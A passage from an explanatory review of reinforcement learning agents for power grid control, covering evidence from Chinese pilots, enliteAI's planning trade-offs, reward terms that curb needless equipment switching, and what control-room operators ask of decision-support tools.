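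Outsiders can check very little of this. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them and split them into training and test sets, so the agent may have been tested on some snapshots it had trained on. Snapshots taken every five minutes over those 42 days would total about 12,100, and the paper doesn't explain why 40% of them are missing. It compares losses with their level before the agent's action, but not with those a conventional optimiser could have achieved.

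*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports on similar agents in another control centre in East China. The agent there worked on top of an existing automatic voltage controller. It corrected every violation in about 3,000 test snapshots and reduced losses by about 1% when its reward included them. The saving may be smaller because the existing controller had already made the easy improvements, but the grids also differ. The operational data are confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

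### A learning agent on a county grid

The documented case closest to an autonomous agent is on a distribution grid, which delivers lower-voltage power to consumers. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began flowing backwards through the local grid. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

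Xinhua describes the response as instant and the line changes as automatic, but doesn't mention whether a dispatcher could approve or veto the changes. A mistake on lines of this size would normally affect far fewer people than one on a transmission grid. The case is therefore weak evidence that an operator would give an agent the same freedom at 400 kilovolts.

The agent's reward isn't public either. Xinhua reports that the local rate of renewable energy use rose by about 32% in a year, but doesn't separate the agent's effect from other changes. Stopping the hydropower stations made room for solar power with little loss of energy if they could store the water for later. If the water ran past the turbines unused, the agent replaced one kind of renewable energy with another.

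### Plans an operator might refuse

enliteAI has tested how its 2022 competition winner could fit into an operator's work. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, used it to plan the next day and to give advice in real time, both on the simulated competition grid. The agent had learned its topology actions from a reward that penalised line overloads, while a separate optimiser handled redispatch.

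For planning, Fuxjäger and colleagues added a setting, α, that lets the operator choose between redispatch and topology actions. At 0 the plan uses only redispatch, and at 1 only topology actions. They ran the agent on about 245 simulated days on which lines would otherwise have been overloaded. The table gives the remaining overloads as a percentage of those with no action, and each of the other columns as a percentage of its highest value.

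| Setting | Remaining overloads | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| α = 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| α = 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| α = 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The three mixed plans are almost equally good at removing overloads, but one involves 30 times as much switching as another. A reward that measures only overloads gives no sensible basis for choosing between them. An operator might settle on 0.5, since moving to 0.75 takes 50% more switching to remove the last 17 points of redispatch. The operator can adjust this setting each day, so the designer doesn't have to build the choice into the reward.

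Switching takes up staff time that the simulator doesn't count. At TenneT, operators order switching actions by telephone, and Viebahn and colleagues point out that they can talk to only a limited number of colleagues at once. Baidu's agent once made 20 changes in four hours in the 2020 competition, which would mean a new set of instructions every 12 minutes on average. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect real operators to skip the less useful topology actions and pay for redispatch instead, which would make the savings smaller than the 60% cut in redispatch costs that the agent achieved in simulation.

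Some of the plans were also sensitive to changes in the wind forecast. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested plans that used only topology actions, changing the forecast either by 10% everywhere or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. Over 75% of the actions still reduced overloads compared with doing nothing, but a small share led to much worse overloads, which the researchers describe as "potentially disastrous". An average over all the actions would hide these cases, so operators would need to see how each plan performs under several forecasts. The planning tests also left out the opponent, so they don't show how the plans would perform after an unexpected line failure.

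In real time, the assistant searches for remedies when it detects an overload and shows the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator can simulate each option and must confirm one before it is applied. The design includes an N-1 analysis of the resulting grid, which was not part of the agent's reward. Fuxjäger and colleagues built a working prototype but didn't test it with operators.

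Designers can also discourage unnecessary operations through the reward. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with staff of the grid operator ISO New England to train agents to control voltage on a simulated 200-bus grid by adjusting transformers. Without a reward for leaving equipment alone, three agents averaged between 15 and 16 adjustments per case. With a bonus of 2 for each piece of equipment left alone, one agent's average fell to under 11.

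This is unusually direct evidence that a missing reward term caused behaviour that operators dislike, and that adding the term helped. But the agent earns the bonus even while a voltage is out of range, so too large a bonus would teach it to leave violations alone. LJNAgent's bonus for inaction could have had a similar effect with overloads.

### What operators ask for

Operators seem to want more automation but have reservations. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, sent a questionnaire to grid operators in the Nordic countries. The 15 respondents described more active work to keep the grid balanced and considered automation essential, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of past experience with outdated systems and too many tools.

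Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, and the questionnaire was about automation in general, so it doesn't show how operators would respond to a learning agent. But the complaint about too many tools is a useful warning to developers who plan to add another screen.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. The researchers found that operators' needs depend on how much time they have. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain and operators want to explore without committing to a plan. Closer to real time, they need a set of plans they can adopt in stages, and after a sudden outage they need one good plan quickly. The table compares these needs and the researchers' proposed designs with what current systems offer.

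| Need | Current systems |
|---|---|
| Several plans with their trade-offs, hours ahead | GridOptions and enliteAI's planner offer this. A typical competition agent produces one action at a time. |
| One quick plan after an outage, tested against the next failure | enliteAI's prototype includes such a test. GridOptions works from forecasts and doesn't cover this case. |
| A way to fix one substation's layout and ask for a new plan around it | Koster and colleagues propose this for GridOptions, which currently gives only one-way advice. |
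| An alert when a plan stops working | AINETUS predicts agent failures, but has no published test with operators. |

The ability to fix part of a plan could also help with reward misspecification. An operator who knows that a certain breaker is unreliable can rule it out, even though the reward function doesn't account for this. If a tool offers only a finished recommendation, the operator has to reject the whole plan and start again.

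*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* treats making an agent's recommendations auditable as a separate challenge from making the agent perform well. The agent's own estimate of an action's value would not be enough for an audit, because it predicts future reward and so leaves out anything the reward leaves out, such as N-1 security or voltage margins.
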